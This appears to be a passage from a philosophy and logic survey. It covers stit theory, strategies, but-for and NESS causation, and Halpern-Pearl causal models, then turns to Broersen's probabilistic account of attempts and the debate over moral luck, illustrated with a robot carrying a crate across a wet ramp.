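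He tries two formulas for a's responsibility in the larger model, and neither works alone, but a combination of them does. Whenever the cyclists crash and b has followed the procedure, a brings it about that *if b follows the procedure, they crash*. Swerving right guarantees this conditional, which would have been false if a had swerved left and b had followed the procedure. So the larger model preserves a's part in the crash, but only conditionally. Whether we may drop the condition depends on what b is. If b is a machine built to swerve left, it seems reasonable to treat its swerve as fixed and hold a answerable for the crash, but if b is a person who could have watched the path, we should keep b's other option in the model.

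### Strategies

An agent that can act again after a chance event may be able to correct the result. Describing this requires strategies, which *Strategic Oughts* (Horty 2001) defines as functions from moments to the actions available at those moments.

A strategy for an agent assigns one of the agent's choices to each moment it covers. It admits a history through m if, at every covered moment on the history from m onwards, the history belongs to the assigned choice. It guarantees A at m if A is true at m/h for every history h that it admits. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, uses the term causal ability for the ability to see to something by a single choice, which is the case where the strategy covers only m.

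Suppose that the robot can now set off at one fixed speed or wait, and that it has a brake. Part-way across, at a moment s, its wheels may begin to slide. The robot can then brake, which is certain to stop the slide and let it finish the crossing at a crawl, or it can drive on and risk the crate. If no slide begins, the crossing is safe. This gives five histories:

| History | What happens | The crate at the end |
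|---|---|---|
| k1 | sets off, no slide | delivered intact |
| k2 | sets off, slides, brakes | delivered intact |
| k3 | sets off, slides, drives on | delivered intact |
| k4 | sets off, slides, drives on | broken |
| k5 | waits | intact, not delivered |

The choice to set off contains k1 to k4, so it does not guarantee a delivery. The strategy "set off, and brake if the wheels slide" admits only k1 and k2. The crate arrives whole on both, so this strategy guarantees the delivery, although no single choice at the foot of the ramp does.

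This works because the robot has a choice after the slide begins and nothing can go wrong after it brakes. On the original ramp it had no choice after setting off, so a strategy could guarantee no more than a single choice could. Repeated attempts don't always guarantee success either. If the robot can fetch a new crate after every accident, but its wheels may slip on every crossing, there is still a history on which every crossing fails. To brake at the right time, the robot must also be able to tell that its wheels are sliding. Broersen and Herzig discuss this kind of problem about strategies and knowledge in *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies*.

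Belnap doubts that following a strategy guarantees an outcome. Even when the agent knows of its strategy and sticks to it, he speaks of a guarantee only in a "somewhat Pickwickian or conditional sense", not the ordinary one. The tree supports this doubt, because k4 is still possible when the robot sets off, whatever the robot plans to do. Since k2 and k4 both pass through s, they are undivided at m, and no choice at m can separate them.

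By setting off, the robot sees to it that if it brakes whenever its wheels slide, the crate will be delivered intact. This conditional is true on k1 to k4 but false on k5, where the robot never fails to brake in a slide and the crate still isn't delivered. So the conditional is not settled at m, and setting off guarantees it. An agent that adopts a strategy can therefore be credited with a real guarantee, but the outcome also depends on its later choices.

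Strategies matter for credit as well as for ability. If the robot follows the strategy and its wheels slide, it brakes and delivers the crate on k2. On the achievement reading, it saw to the delivery, with s as the witness. If it follows the same strategy and the wheels never slide, its only real choice on k1 was to set off. That choice also left k4 open, so the robot did not see to the delivery. On this reading, the robot therefore gets credit for the delivery when it nearly has an accident but not when the crossing goes smoothly.

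To credit the robot in both cases, we need an operator that takes its strategy into account. Boudou and Lorini mention one, proposed by Broersen and others, which expresses that a group performs a strategy that ensures an outcome whatever strategy the other agents follow. But k1 alone does not show which strategy the robot was following, because a reckless robot that would have driven on through a slide could have produced the same history. The two robots differ in what they would have done at s, a moment neither reached. For a robot, we may be able to find this out from its program.

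If the program makes the robot brake automatically, we can also leave k3 and k4 out of the tree, as in the model that fixes the cyclist's reflex. The choice to set off then contains only k1 and k2, and the robot sees to the delivery by a single choice at m. Belnap's doubt no longer applies, because there is no later choice at which the robot could abandon the strategy. But if the brake can fail, the outcome still depends on chance after the robot's last choice, and the robot again sees to neither the delivery nor the breakage.

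## Weaker ties between an agent and an outcome

When a robot crosses the wet ramp fast and drops its crate, most people would say that it broke the crate. But the robot did not see to it that the crate broke, because crossing fast did not guarantee that outcome. To account for the common judgment, we need a relation between agent and outcome that is weaker than a guarantee. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed several, most of which compare what the agent did with what it could have done instead.

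### If the agent had acted differently

Courts often use a but-for test: an act caused some harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the act. We can write this down with Sergot's operator for acting differently. On the tree, [ā]A is true at m/h just in case A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m outside the choice that a makes at m/h. ⟨ā⟩A is true just in case A is true on at least one such history. With B for "the crate will be broken a minute from now", this gives two conditions:

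- Kanger's condition, B ∧ [ā]¬B: the crate will break, and it would not have broken if the robot had chosen any other option.
- Pörn's condition, B ∧ ⟨ā⟩¬B: the crate will break, and it might not have broken if the robot had chosen another option.

Kanger and Ingmar Pörn, a later logician of action, each gave a definition that combined the condition with a guarantee. Here we drop the guarantee and examine each condition on its own.

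At m/h2, the robot crosses fast and the crate breaks. The histories outside the robot's choice are h3, h4 and h5. Kanger's condition fails because the crate also breaks on h4, where the robot crosses slowly. Pörn's condition holds because the crate stays whole on h3 and h5.

The robot fails Kanger's condition because it had a second dangerous option, which is a poor reason to excuse it. In Sergot's example of the vase on the table, the condition is no longer met once we add that the agent could have dislodged the vase by jolting the table instead of lifting it. The condition can also be too easy to meet. A sleeping foreman has only one option, so no histories lie outside his choice and [ā]¬B is vacuously true. He would meet Kanger's condition for everything that happens, unless we also require that the agent had another option.

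Pörn's condition is too weak. Suppose an agent carries the vase outdoors and it starts to rain. If the agent had left the vase indoors, it might not have rained, so the agent meets the condition with respect to the rain. Still, deliberative stit implies Pörn's condition, and so do the two relations below. We can therefore use it to rule outcomes out, since an outcome that fails it had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

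### The agent could have prevented it

A better candidate asks whether the agent had an option that would have ruled the outcome out:

B ∧ ◇[a]¬B

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to several moves. Under its definition, a group of agents is responsible for a state of affairs if it occurs and the group earlier had a strategy that would have prevented it. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) calls the single-agent version "counterfactual responsibility". Naumov and Tao had studied that version for agents who all act once and at the same time.

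The robot meets this condition on h2, because waiting would have ruled out a breakage. The second half of the formula already appeared in the account of risk, so the condition amounts to an avoidable risk that turned out badly. The condition also restores the robot's credit for delivering the crate whole on h1, because the robot could have prevented the delivery by waiting.

The condition handles Sergot's examples well. The agent that lifted the table could have left it alone, and it doesn't matter that the agent could also have jolted the table. None of the agent's options would have prevented the rain, so the rain is not its doing. But the agent could have kept the vase indoors, so the vase's being outside in the rain is its doing.

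An agent can see to an outcome without meeting this condition, so the condition is not just a weaker form of stit. A robot that waits sees to it that the crate will be intact, but it does not meet the condition because it could not have guaranteed a broken crate. Shi similarly proves that counterfactual responsibility and a form of responsibility for seeing to something cannot be defined in terms of each other.

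Who could have prevented an outcome also depends on the order of moves. In Shi's main example, a board can recommend clemency for a prisoner, and the governor can then grant or refuse it. If the prisoner goes free, either of them could have prevented it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the prisoner stays in prison, and only the governor could have prevented that, because the board could not ensure his release. If the governor decides first and the board second, their positions are reversed.

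A more serious problem is that the condition still requires a guarantee, though now from an alternative to the agent's actual choice. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that a tile would fall on the crate while the robot waited. Then neither waiting nor any other choice would have guaranteed an intact crate, so the robot that crossed fast no longer meets the condition, although the tile played no part in the breakage. Similarly, a vandal who pushes a crate off a ledge would not meet the condition if a passer-by could have pushed it off instead.

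*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) offers a remedy for the case of other agents by separating two notions. Strategic responsibility requires that the agent had an option that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did. Causal responsibility holds the others' strategies fixed and requires only an option that would have avoided the outcome against those. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If one picks heads and the other tails, neither had a move that was sure to produce a match, but each would have produced one by switching. The vandal is responsible in the causal sense, because the passer-by did not push. Treating the tile in the same way would require a fact about whether it would have fallen if the robot had waited, which the original tree does not contain.

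### A needed part of a sufficient set

The but-for test has a well-known weakness: if two people each do enough to cause a harm, neither act was necessary. Legal theorists therefore also use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, builds this test into stit, in a chapter based on joint work with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. An agent's act is a NESS cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of acts that agents actually perform together and that meets two requirements:

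- The outcome occurs on every history on which agents perform all the acts in the set.
- No smaller part of the set is enough to guarantee the outcome.

Canavotto also defines a but-for cause, which is easier to satisfy than Kanger's condition when there are several agents. An agent's act is a but-for cause only if each of that agent's alternative acts would have avoided the outcome, given what the other agents actually did. If the vandal pushes and the passer-by does not, the push is a but-for cause of the breakage, but Kanger's condition fails because the passer-by might have pushed.

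The robot is the only agent on h2, so its crossing is the only act that could form a sufficient set. The crossing did not guarantee a breakage, so it fails the NESS test. With a single agent, the test is equivalent to deliberative stit. An act that does not guarantee the outcome by itself can pass only if it does so together with other agents' acts, and chance events do not count as acts.

The verdict changes if we treat Nature as an agent that chooses whether the ramp is safe at both speeds, only at low speed, or at neither. If the ramp is safe only at low speed, the fast crossing is a NESS cause, because the crossing and the state of the ramp together guarantee a breakage and neither does so alone. The crossing is also a but-for cause. If the ramp is safe at neither speed, the crossing is still a NESS cause but not a but-for cause, because a slow crossing would have broken the crate too.

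In the original tree, without Nature as an agent, the verdicts are as follows:

| Relation to the robot's choice at m | Breakage on h2 (crosses fast) | Delivery on h1 (crosses fast) | Intact crate on h5 (waits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberative stit | no | no | yes |
| Kanger's condition | no | no | no |
| Pörn's condition | yes | yes | yes |
| could have prevented it | yes | yes | no |
| NESS cause | no | no | yes |

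The could-have-prevented condition is therefore the best of the four for the breakage, because Pörn's condition would also make the robot answerable for the weather.

### Two causes at once, and a cause that comes too late

Two standard cases show what these relations miss. Robots a and b stand above a crate, and each can drop a weight or hold it. Either weight alone is certain to break the crate. In the first case, overdetermination, both robots drop their weights, which land together. In the second, pre-emption, both drop their weights, but a's lands first and b's falls on the fragments. Most people would say that both robots broke the crate in the first case and that only a did in the second.

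In a second kind of pre-emption, one agent is a backup. Robot a drops its weight, while b keeps hold of its own and could have dropped it later if the crate had still been whole.

The table shows which robots stand in each relation to the breakage:

| Relation | Weights land together | a's weight lands first | b is in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberative stit | both | both | a |
| Kanger's condition | neither | neither | neither |
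| Pörn's condition | both | both | a |
| could have prevented it | neither | neither | neither |
| NESS cause | both | both | a |

Deliberative stit handles overdetermination without difficulty, because each robot's choice guaranteed that the crate would break, and the crate could have survived if both had held on. Canavotto obtains the corresponding result for two gunmen whose shots are each enough to kill. Each shot is a NESS cause of the death, but neither is a but-for cause. The could-have-prevented condition handles this case badly, because neither robot could have saved the crate alone.

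No row distinguishes the first two columns. A relation defined only by options and final results cannot distinguish them, because the robots have the same options in both cases and each combination of options leads to the same result for the crate. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes a related objection to the NESS test, using the usual example of Suzy and Billy throwing stones at a bottle, where Suzy's hits first. It argues that the test does not define what makes a set of events sufficient. Canavotto defines sufficiency as a guarantee on every history, but by that definition Billy's throw is sufficient too. She restricts her logic to acts completed in one step and leaves acts spread over time to later work.

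Measures based on what players could have prevented have the same problem. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), Suzy and Billy each have a causal backward responsibility of 1/2, although Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 on a measure from the literature on causal models.

We can distinguish the two robots by asking about an earlier time. Say that a's weight takes one second to land and b's takes two. Then only a saw to it that the crate would be broken within one second. This works whenever the cause that was prevented from acting would have been slower. It doesn't work if both weights would have arrived at the same instant and a's knocked b's aside, since the crate would then have broken at that instant even without a.

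### Structural causal models

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the most widely used account of what caused a particular event. It describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable gets its value from an equation involving other variables. To find out what would have happened if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and solve the remaining equations again.

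*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) sets out Halpern's latest version of the definition. That certain variables have certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The variables have those values, and the outcome occurs.
- There is some set of other variables such that, if we keep these at their actual values and give the candidate variables different ones, the outcome does not occur.
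- No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first two conditions.

The second condition handles pre-emption. For the two weights, the variables record whether each robot drops its weight, whether each weight hits an unbroken crate, and whether the crate ends up broken. In fact, b's weight does not hit an unbroken crate. If we keep that fact fixed and suppose that a had not dropped its weight, neither weight hits an unbroken crate and the crate survives, so a's drop is a cause. If we suppose instead that b had not dropped its weight, a's weight still breaks the crate, whichever other facts we keep fixed, so b's drop is not a cause. The definition can distinguish the two drops because it can hold intermediate facts fixed, such as which weight hit. A stit tree can also contain those facts, but none of the relations in the tables uses them.

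When the weights land at the same time, neither drop is a cause by itself on this definition, because the other weight is enough to produce the outcome. The two drops together are the cause, and each is part of it.

For the crate on the ramp, we need an exogenous variable for the state of the ramp and an equation that gives the result for each speed. The fast crossing then caused the breakage, because the crate would have survived if the robot had waited. A slow crossing might have broken the crate too, but the definition requires only one alternative value that avoids the outcome. Most people would give the same verdict. But like the model with Nature as an agent, it assumes that the ramp had a definite response to each speed, even those the robot never tried.

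The verdict also depends on the choice of variables. If we leave out which weight hit the crate, the equations for pre-emption are the same as those for overdetermination, and b's drop becomes part of the cause. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that closely related models can give different verdicts about what caused what, and consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. Their view seems right when the poorer model omits a fact, such as which weight hit. It helps less with the ramp, where the dispute is over whether there is any such fact.

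#### Translating between the two

Causal models and stit trees don't match up directly. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) points out that stit relates an agent to a state of the world, while philosophers usually define actual causation as a relation between two events. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) describes a logic that can refer to actions themselves as more suitable for planning.

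A stit tree with a single moment of choice can be roughly translated into a causal model. Each agent gets a variable whose values are its options, and an exogenous variable stands for chance. The independence of agents then corresponds to the fact that we can set their variables in any combination. The translation is harder when one agent responds to another. A causal model can have an equation that makes b drop its weight if and only if a does not, but simultaneous choices in a stit tree can't depend on each other in this way, so we have to put b's response at a later moment.

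There has been little work on a full translation. A master's thesis, *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, aims to interpret stit logic in terms of causal models and notes that few people have studied the relation. *Causal Kripke Models* (2023) starts instead from Halpern and Pearl's causal models. It places them among possible worlds, adds operators for possibility, time and knowledge, and gives a complete set of axioms for the result.

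Two papers from 2025 remove some of the obstacles. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* defines actual causes for models whose equations need not fix a single result, which brings these models closer to trees with real chance. Its definition still gives the expected answer that Billy's throw did not break the bottle. *Causality Without Causal Models* restates the definition of a cause without variables or equations. Roughly, φ causes ψ if both are true, there is some further truth τ such that ψ would have been false if φ had been false and τ still true, and φ contains nothing superfluous. We have to choose in advance which truths can serve as τ.

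This definition needs only a language with a suitable conditional for "if it had been that". Stit trees do not include one, but Canavotto proposes three ways of interpreting such conditionals on them. Combining the definition with this proposal looks like a promising way to define a causal stit. However, it would not settle which conditionals are true when chance is involved, and the verdict about the ramp depends on that.

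### Too many people could have prevented it

Almost any accident would have been avoided if one of many people had done something else. The foreman could have locked the gate to the ramp that morning, and a passing colleague could have taken the crate from the robot. Yazdanpanah and colleagues look for a preventive strategy at any earlier point in the history, so their definition would make many people responsible for a broken crate.

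The problem extends beyond the weaker conditions. In Canavotto's example, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, a bystander who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, stands petrified with fear. Alice did not guarantee the death, because Beth could have prevented it, and stit attributes it to neither woman. Dan would have lived if Alice had not fired or if Beth had struck Alice's arm, so both women meet Kanger's condition, and therefore Pörn's and the could-have-prevented condition as well. Firing and standing still also make up a minimal sufficient set, so both are NESS causes. All four alternatives to stit therefore attribute the death to both women.

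Yazdanpanah and colleagues require that a responsible group have no superfluous members. If Beth could have saved Dan by herself, she and a second bystander do not form a responsible group, but Beth alone is still responsible.

Their other restriction is that an agent's strategy must prescribe the same act in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. They illustrate it with four visitors who drop pills into a king's wine. N and E carry one and three grams of poison, and W and S carry three and five grams of an antidote. A gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and a surplus of four grams of either is fatal. All four drop their pills, and the king dies of the surplus antidote. None of them alone could have made sure that he lived. W and S together could have, if W had dropped his pill and S had kept his. N and W could not, because their plan of keeping both pills back would have worked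 only if E dropped his, and they could not know that he would.

This restriction excuses people who lacked the information they would have needed, but not the foreman, who could have locked the gate every morning without knowing anything about crates or ramps. An indiscriminate precaution requires no information, so a great many people could have taken one.

Canavotto limits responsibility differently, by requiring that the outcome be an expected result of the act. The modeller first states which acts oppose which others, for example that striking Alice's arm opposes her shot. An act's expected results are those that follow in every case where nothing opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shot but not of Beth's standing still, so only Alice is responsible. If Carl also fires and somebody steps in front of his bullet, the death is an expected result of his shot, but the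 shot fails the tests for an actual cause. As Canavotto observes, we might accuse Carl of attempted murder but not of homicide.

The requirement gives the right answer for Beth, but it excludes some people who seem responsible. If Alice and Carl push Dan off a cliff and neither push would have been enough alone, his death is not an expected result of either push. Canavotto holds only the pair responsible, because we can't rule out that each one's contribution was accidental. But each of them pushed him, so they are more like the woman who fired than the one who stood by.

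The results for the ramp are no better, even if we treat Nature as an agent. If a slippery ramp does not count as opposing the crossing, neither breakage nor delivery is an expected result of crossing fast. If it does count, delivery is the only expected result, so the robot would be responsible for its successful deliveries but never for its accidents.

Canavotto notes that under criminal law in England and the United States, a bystander is generally liable for failing to act only if she had a duty of care or had created the danger herself. This rule explains why Beth would be liable if she were a police officer on duty, even though her options and their results would be the same.

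We can also keep several relations instead of narrowing a single one. Shi pairs counterfactual responsibility with a demanding form of responsibility for seeing to something. For the second, the agent must have been able to guarantee the outcome from the start, must have kept that ability throughout, and must have made the move that removed the last possibility of failure. The achievement stit requires only the last condition. Under it, a doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and cures him on the seventh gets full credit, even though the patient could have died at any time before then. Under Shi's definition, the doctor gets no credit. On h2, with Nature again as a player, the robot could have prevented the breakage but was never able to guarantee that the breakage would happen, so it is responsible only in the counterfactual sense.

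Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, separates three notions of responsibility for agents who move at the same time. An agent is actively responsible if it ensured the outcome, passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, and causally responsible if its contribution was necessary in some minimal chain of causes. A fourth notion combines strategic and causal responsibility. Karimian shows that these notions do not always apply to the same agents, and also splits the causes of an outcome into separate sets of moves, each sufficient by itself, to deal with overdetermination and pre-emption.

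This division answers much of the objection. Beth and the foreman could have prevented what happened, but it is a mistake to treat that as having done it. Passive responsibility can therefore be common without being serious, and we can use duties to decide which cases deserve attention.

Another response is to measure how much each agent contributed. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two cars that approach a junction in snow. Either car can brake, but the first fails to stop with a chance of 0.2 and the second with a chance of 0.6. They crash unless at least one stops. Suppose neither brakes. For each set of cars, we calculate the chance of a crash if those cars do what they actually did and the rest try to avoid it:

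| Cars that keep to what they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

A car's share is the amount by which adding it to the set raises the chance of a crash, averaged over the two orders in which we can add the cars. For the first car this is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and for the second it is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, which is the chance of a crash given how the cars behaved (1) minus the lowest chance they could have achieved (0.12).

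In the ramp example, the method gives a robot that crosses fast a 0.2 share of responsibility for the breakage and one that crosses slowly a 0.05 share, since waiting would have reduced the chance to 0. Under Mu and Najib's all-or-nothing definition, which is based on the NESS test, neither robot is responsible, because neither crossing guaranteed a breakage. The shares therefore reflect a difference in risk that the all-or-nothing definition leaves out. But they depend only on the strategies and the chances, so a robot that crosses fast and delivers its crate whole gets the same 0.2 as one that breaks it.

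## Probability, attempts and luck

A robot that crosses the wet ramp fast has a 0.2 chance of breaking its crate, and none of the operators described so far can express that probability. Jan Broersen added probabilities to the "sees to it" operator. In his notation, [a xstit≥c]A means that agent a takes an option that a believes has at least a c chance of resulting in A at the next moment. He also used these probabilities to define attempts, and argued that two people who take the same risk deserve the same moral judgment even if only one of them causes harm.

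### Adding up the chances

Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, gives the example of someone opening a door. She knows what she has chosen to do and thinks it unlikely that anyone is holding the door shut from the other side. If someone is, her choice fails. So an agent can be wrong about what others, who may include Nature, are choosing at the same moment, but not about its own choice.

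We find a's chance of success for an outcome A as follows:

1. For each other agent, a has a probability for every option open to that agent. The probabilities for one agent's options add up to 1, and none of them is 0.
2. The choice that a is making has probability 1.
3. A combination of choices, one from each agent, leads to a single next state. The probability of that state is the product of the probabilities of the choices.
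4. The chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all the states that a's choice leaves open and in which A is true.

[a xstit≥c]A is true just in case this sum is at least c.

For the crate, we need the model in which Nature decides whether the ramp is safe at either speed (0.8), only at low speed (0.15) or at neither (0.05). The next moment is the end of the minute, and we assume for now that the robot's beliefs match these chances. A slow crossing delivers the crate in the first two cases, so its chance of success is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The full results are:

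| Option | Intact | Delivered and intact | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross fast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| cross slowly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot crosses fast, it sees to the delivery with a chance of at least 0.8, and this is true even on the history where the crate breaks. Unlike the other stit operators, the probabilistic one doesn't imply that the outcome occurs.

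With a bound of 1, the operator is equivalent to an ordinary guarantee. This equivalence depends on the rule that no real option of another agent has probability 0, so an agent cannot be certain of something that might fail. The rule is a strong idealisation, because people often overlook possibilities.

Combining outcomes also lowers the bound. If an agent has a chance of at least c of A and at least k of B, it has a chance of at least c + k − 1 of both. Suppose a robot carries twenty crates and exactly one always falls, with each crate equally likely to fall. The robot has a 0.95 chance of delivering any given crate, but no chance of delivering all twenty.

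Broersen justifies the multiplication in step 3 by the independence of agents, but that condition requires only that every combination of choices be possible. To multiply, we must also assume that one agent's choice is no evidence about another's. Suppose the robot believes that the foreman locks the gate on one morning in ten, usually when the forecast suggests the ramp will be at its worst. By Broersen's rule, a slow crossing has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of ending in a breakage. The robot should assign a lower probability, because the gate will be locked on most of the dangerous mornings.

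### Attempts

If every choice with some chance of A were an attempt at A, crossing fast would be an attempt to break the crate and also an attempt not to break it. Nor can we require a high chance, because people buy lottery tickets in an attempt to win the jackpot. Broersen therefore compares the agent's options. Agent a attempts A, written [a xatt]A, just in case two conditions hold:

- None of a's options has a higher chance of A than the one a takes.
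- At least one of a's options has a lower chance of A.

The second condition ensures that no choice is an attempt at both A and not-A. The option with the highest chance of A has the lowest chance of not-A, so it could also have the highest chance of not-A only if all the options gave A the same chance.

On this definition, the robot attempts to deliver the crate if it crosses slowly, because that gives it the highest chance of delivery it can get, 0.95, but not if it crosses fast. If it waits, it attempts to keep the crate intact. More generally, an agent attempts any outcome that it guarantees when it could have left that outcome open.

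The chance of "broken" is 0.2 for crossing fast, 0.05 for crossing slowly and 0 for waiting, so crossing fast meets both conditions. Under Broersen's definition, a robot that crosses fast to save half a minute therefore attempts to break its crate. The definition has no condition about what the agent wants, and the rule against attempting both A and not-A only stops us from adding that the robot attempts to keep the crate whole. In his 2014 paper on moral luck, Broersen warns that inferring an agent's aim from its chances of success would be "jumping to conclusions".

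In the same paper, Broersen models a drunk driver who has a third option with an even higher chance of hitting someone. Driving home is then not an attempt to hit anyone, and Broersen describes it as negligent. We could likewise say that the robot's crossing is not an attempt to break its crate if we suppose that it can also drive off the side of the ramp, which is certain to break the crate. But then whether the robot is trying to break its crate depends on an option it may never have considered. If the engineers remove that option by fitting a guard rail, the robot is again trying to break its crate, even though it crosses at the same speed.

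Most agents have some surer way of causing harm, so this mistake would be rare in a detailed model. But the definition would then have the opposite fault of excluding real attempts. A poisoner who uses a weak poison because it is hard to trace, when he could have used a gun, would not be attempting murder, and someone who buys one lottery ticket when they could have bought two would not be attempting to win.

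The definition does not mention purpose. Lorini and Herzig (2008), in *A logic of intention and attempt*, analyse intention and attempt together, and Broersen says that they treat an attempt as a mental action with only indirect effects on the world. If we added "a aims at A" to Broersen's conditions, the fast robot would no longer count as trying to break its crate. To count the poisoner as having made an attempt, we would also have to drop the requirement of the highest chance, which would leave little of the original definition.

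### Two drunk drivers

Broersen's main example is a pair of stories. In both, a man drinks ten beers and drives home very carefully, knowing that he is taking a risk. In the first, the police stop him after a kilometre, measure 0.15% alcohol in his blood and fine him 300 euros. In the second, after a kilometre he hits and kills someone crossing the road. The police again measure 0.15%, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

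Broersen concludes that the law may treat the two drivers differently but that morally there is nothing to choose between them. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. Up to the end of that kilometre, the two drivers made the same choices and took the same risk.
2. Neither driver controlled whether someone would be crossing the road.
3. People are morally responsible only for what is under their control.
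4. So the two drivers are equally responsible, morally speaking.
5. Legal responsibility can differ from moral responsibility, and the law has its own reasons for attending to outcomes.
6. So the difference between the penalties is no evidence of a moral difference.

To express the two kinds of judgment, he uses a device of Alan Ross Anderson's, a sentence Viol that is true when the agent has violated the relevant code. A moral prohibition on taking a risk of k or more that A will happen becomes:

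□([a xstit≥k]A → [a xstit≥1]Viol)

Anyone who takes the risk is then certain to be in violation, whatever happens next. The legal prohibition makes the violation depend on the result:

□([a xstit≥k]A → [a xstit≥1](A → Viol))

In Broersen's model, the drunk driver believes he has a 0.4 chance of being stopped and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. If k is 0.1 and A is "he hits someone", both drivers violate the moral prohibition, and so does a third who gets home without incident. Only the driver who hits someone necessarily violates the legal prohibition.

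Broersen then shortens the legal formula to □([a xstit≥1]A → [a xstit≥1]Viol), which he takes to be equivalent. The shorter formula follows from the longer one but does not imply it. A drunk driver with a 0.1 chance of hitting someone never makes it certain that he will, so the shorter formula doesn't apply to him even when he kills a pedestrian, and the example requires the longer one.

Suppose the robot is under similar rules, with k = 0.1 and A as "the crate is broken":

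| What happens | Moral violation? | Legal violation? |
|---|---|---|
| crosses fast, crate arrives whole | yes | no |
| crosses fast, crate breaks | yes | yes |
| crosses slowly, crate arrives whole | no | no |
| crosses slowly, crate breaks | no | no |

The last row shows what Broersen calls moral misfortune, in which a good choice has a bad result. If we set k to 0 in the legal formula, the robot is in violation there too. This would be strict liability, under which every breakage counts as a violation, however carefully the robot crosses.

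We can also write a moral duty to attempt something: □(¬[a xatt]A → [a xstit≥1]Viol). A robot with a duty to attempt delivery has to cross slowly. This duty makes sense on a wet ramp, where the robot can't guarantee a delivery, and resembles a contract that requires best efforts. The definition of attempt works well here because the duty concerns which option the robot takes, not why. It suits prohibitions less well, because whether a fast crossing violates "do not attempt to break the crate" would depend on the guard rail.

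#### Does the law explain the difference?

In support of step 5, Broersen points out that a father can be legally responsible for what his children do without being morally responsible for it. He also gives reasons for the law to punish the second driver more. A court can never be certain that two people ran the same risk, so a worse outcome will always raise the suspicion that the risk was greater. The law also has to regulate a whole society, and a 300-euro fine for a death would send the wrong signal to other potential offenders.

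Broersen's model of the law is too simple for the first driver. In the model, a drunk driver who gets home unseen has not broken the law, which confuses breaking a rule with getting caught. The fine is for driving with that much alcohol in the blood, and the police stop only revealed the offence. Drink-driving law fits Broersen's moral formula better. The law sometimes ignores outcomes in other areas too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes, at least for some offences.

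Broersen thinks people judge the second driver more harshly because their legal views have influenced their moral ones. But he also says the law punishes outcomes partly because the public demands it. If people demand it because they already think the second driver did something worse, we still need to explain why they think so.

### The case for outcome luck

Premise 3 is the most disputed. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel pointed out that we often seem to reject it in practice. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two people shoot to kill, and one fails only because the victim trips just as the bullet arrives. We blame the murderer more, although neither shooter controlled whether the victim would trip. Nagel's cases include a parent who leaves the baby's bath running. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his paper, Nagel thinks the difference we see between such outcomes is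 more than a passing attitude.

Williams's best-known example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams argues that whether such a choice is rationally justified depends partly on luck. He then argues that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck too, or it is not the supreme kind of value.

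Broersen replies by citing Williams's own remark that he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction in terms. The formulas fit that expectation, because an agent who takes a forbidden risk commits a moral violation even if all goes well. But this follows directly from Broersen's definition of a moral violation. Someone who believes in outcome luck would use the other formula for morality too, and nothing in the logic proves them wrong.

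Another of Nagel's arguments uses premise 3 and counts against Broersen. People also don't control the circumstances in which they act, or much of their character. A third man who drank ten beers and would have driven home if his car hadn't been at the garage differs from the other two only in where his car was. If people are responsible only for what they control, it is hard to see why he should be less to blame, yet Broersen's formulas imply that he has done nothing wrong. Nagel thinks that if we also exclude luck in character and upbringing, there is nothing left to hold anyone responsible for. Broersen acknowledges in a footnote that denying outcome luck moves the problem to character and intention, but he doesn't pursue it.

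He could rely on a weaker premise, that people who have the same options and beliefs and make the same choice are equally to blame. This is enough for step 4, and it doesn't cover the man without a car. But he could no longer support the premise with the general idea that luck is irrelevant to morality, since it allows luck in a person's options to matter. He would have to argue instead that we blame people for what they choose and not for what they would have chosen.

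The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also describes a reply that accommodates part of the case for luck. Someone can be responsible for more than another person without being more responsible. On this view, the second driver is responsible for a death and the first is not, but they are equally blameworthy. This explains much of how we treat them. Only the second driver owes the family an explanation, and he can't meet that obligation by pointing out that others drove home just as drunk. Williams observed that even a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own has a special reason to regret what he did, and we would think it strange if he felt only what a bystander feels.

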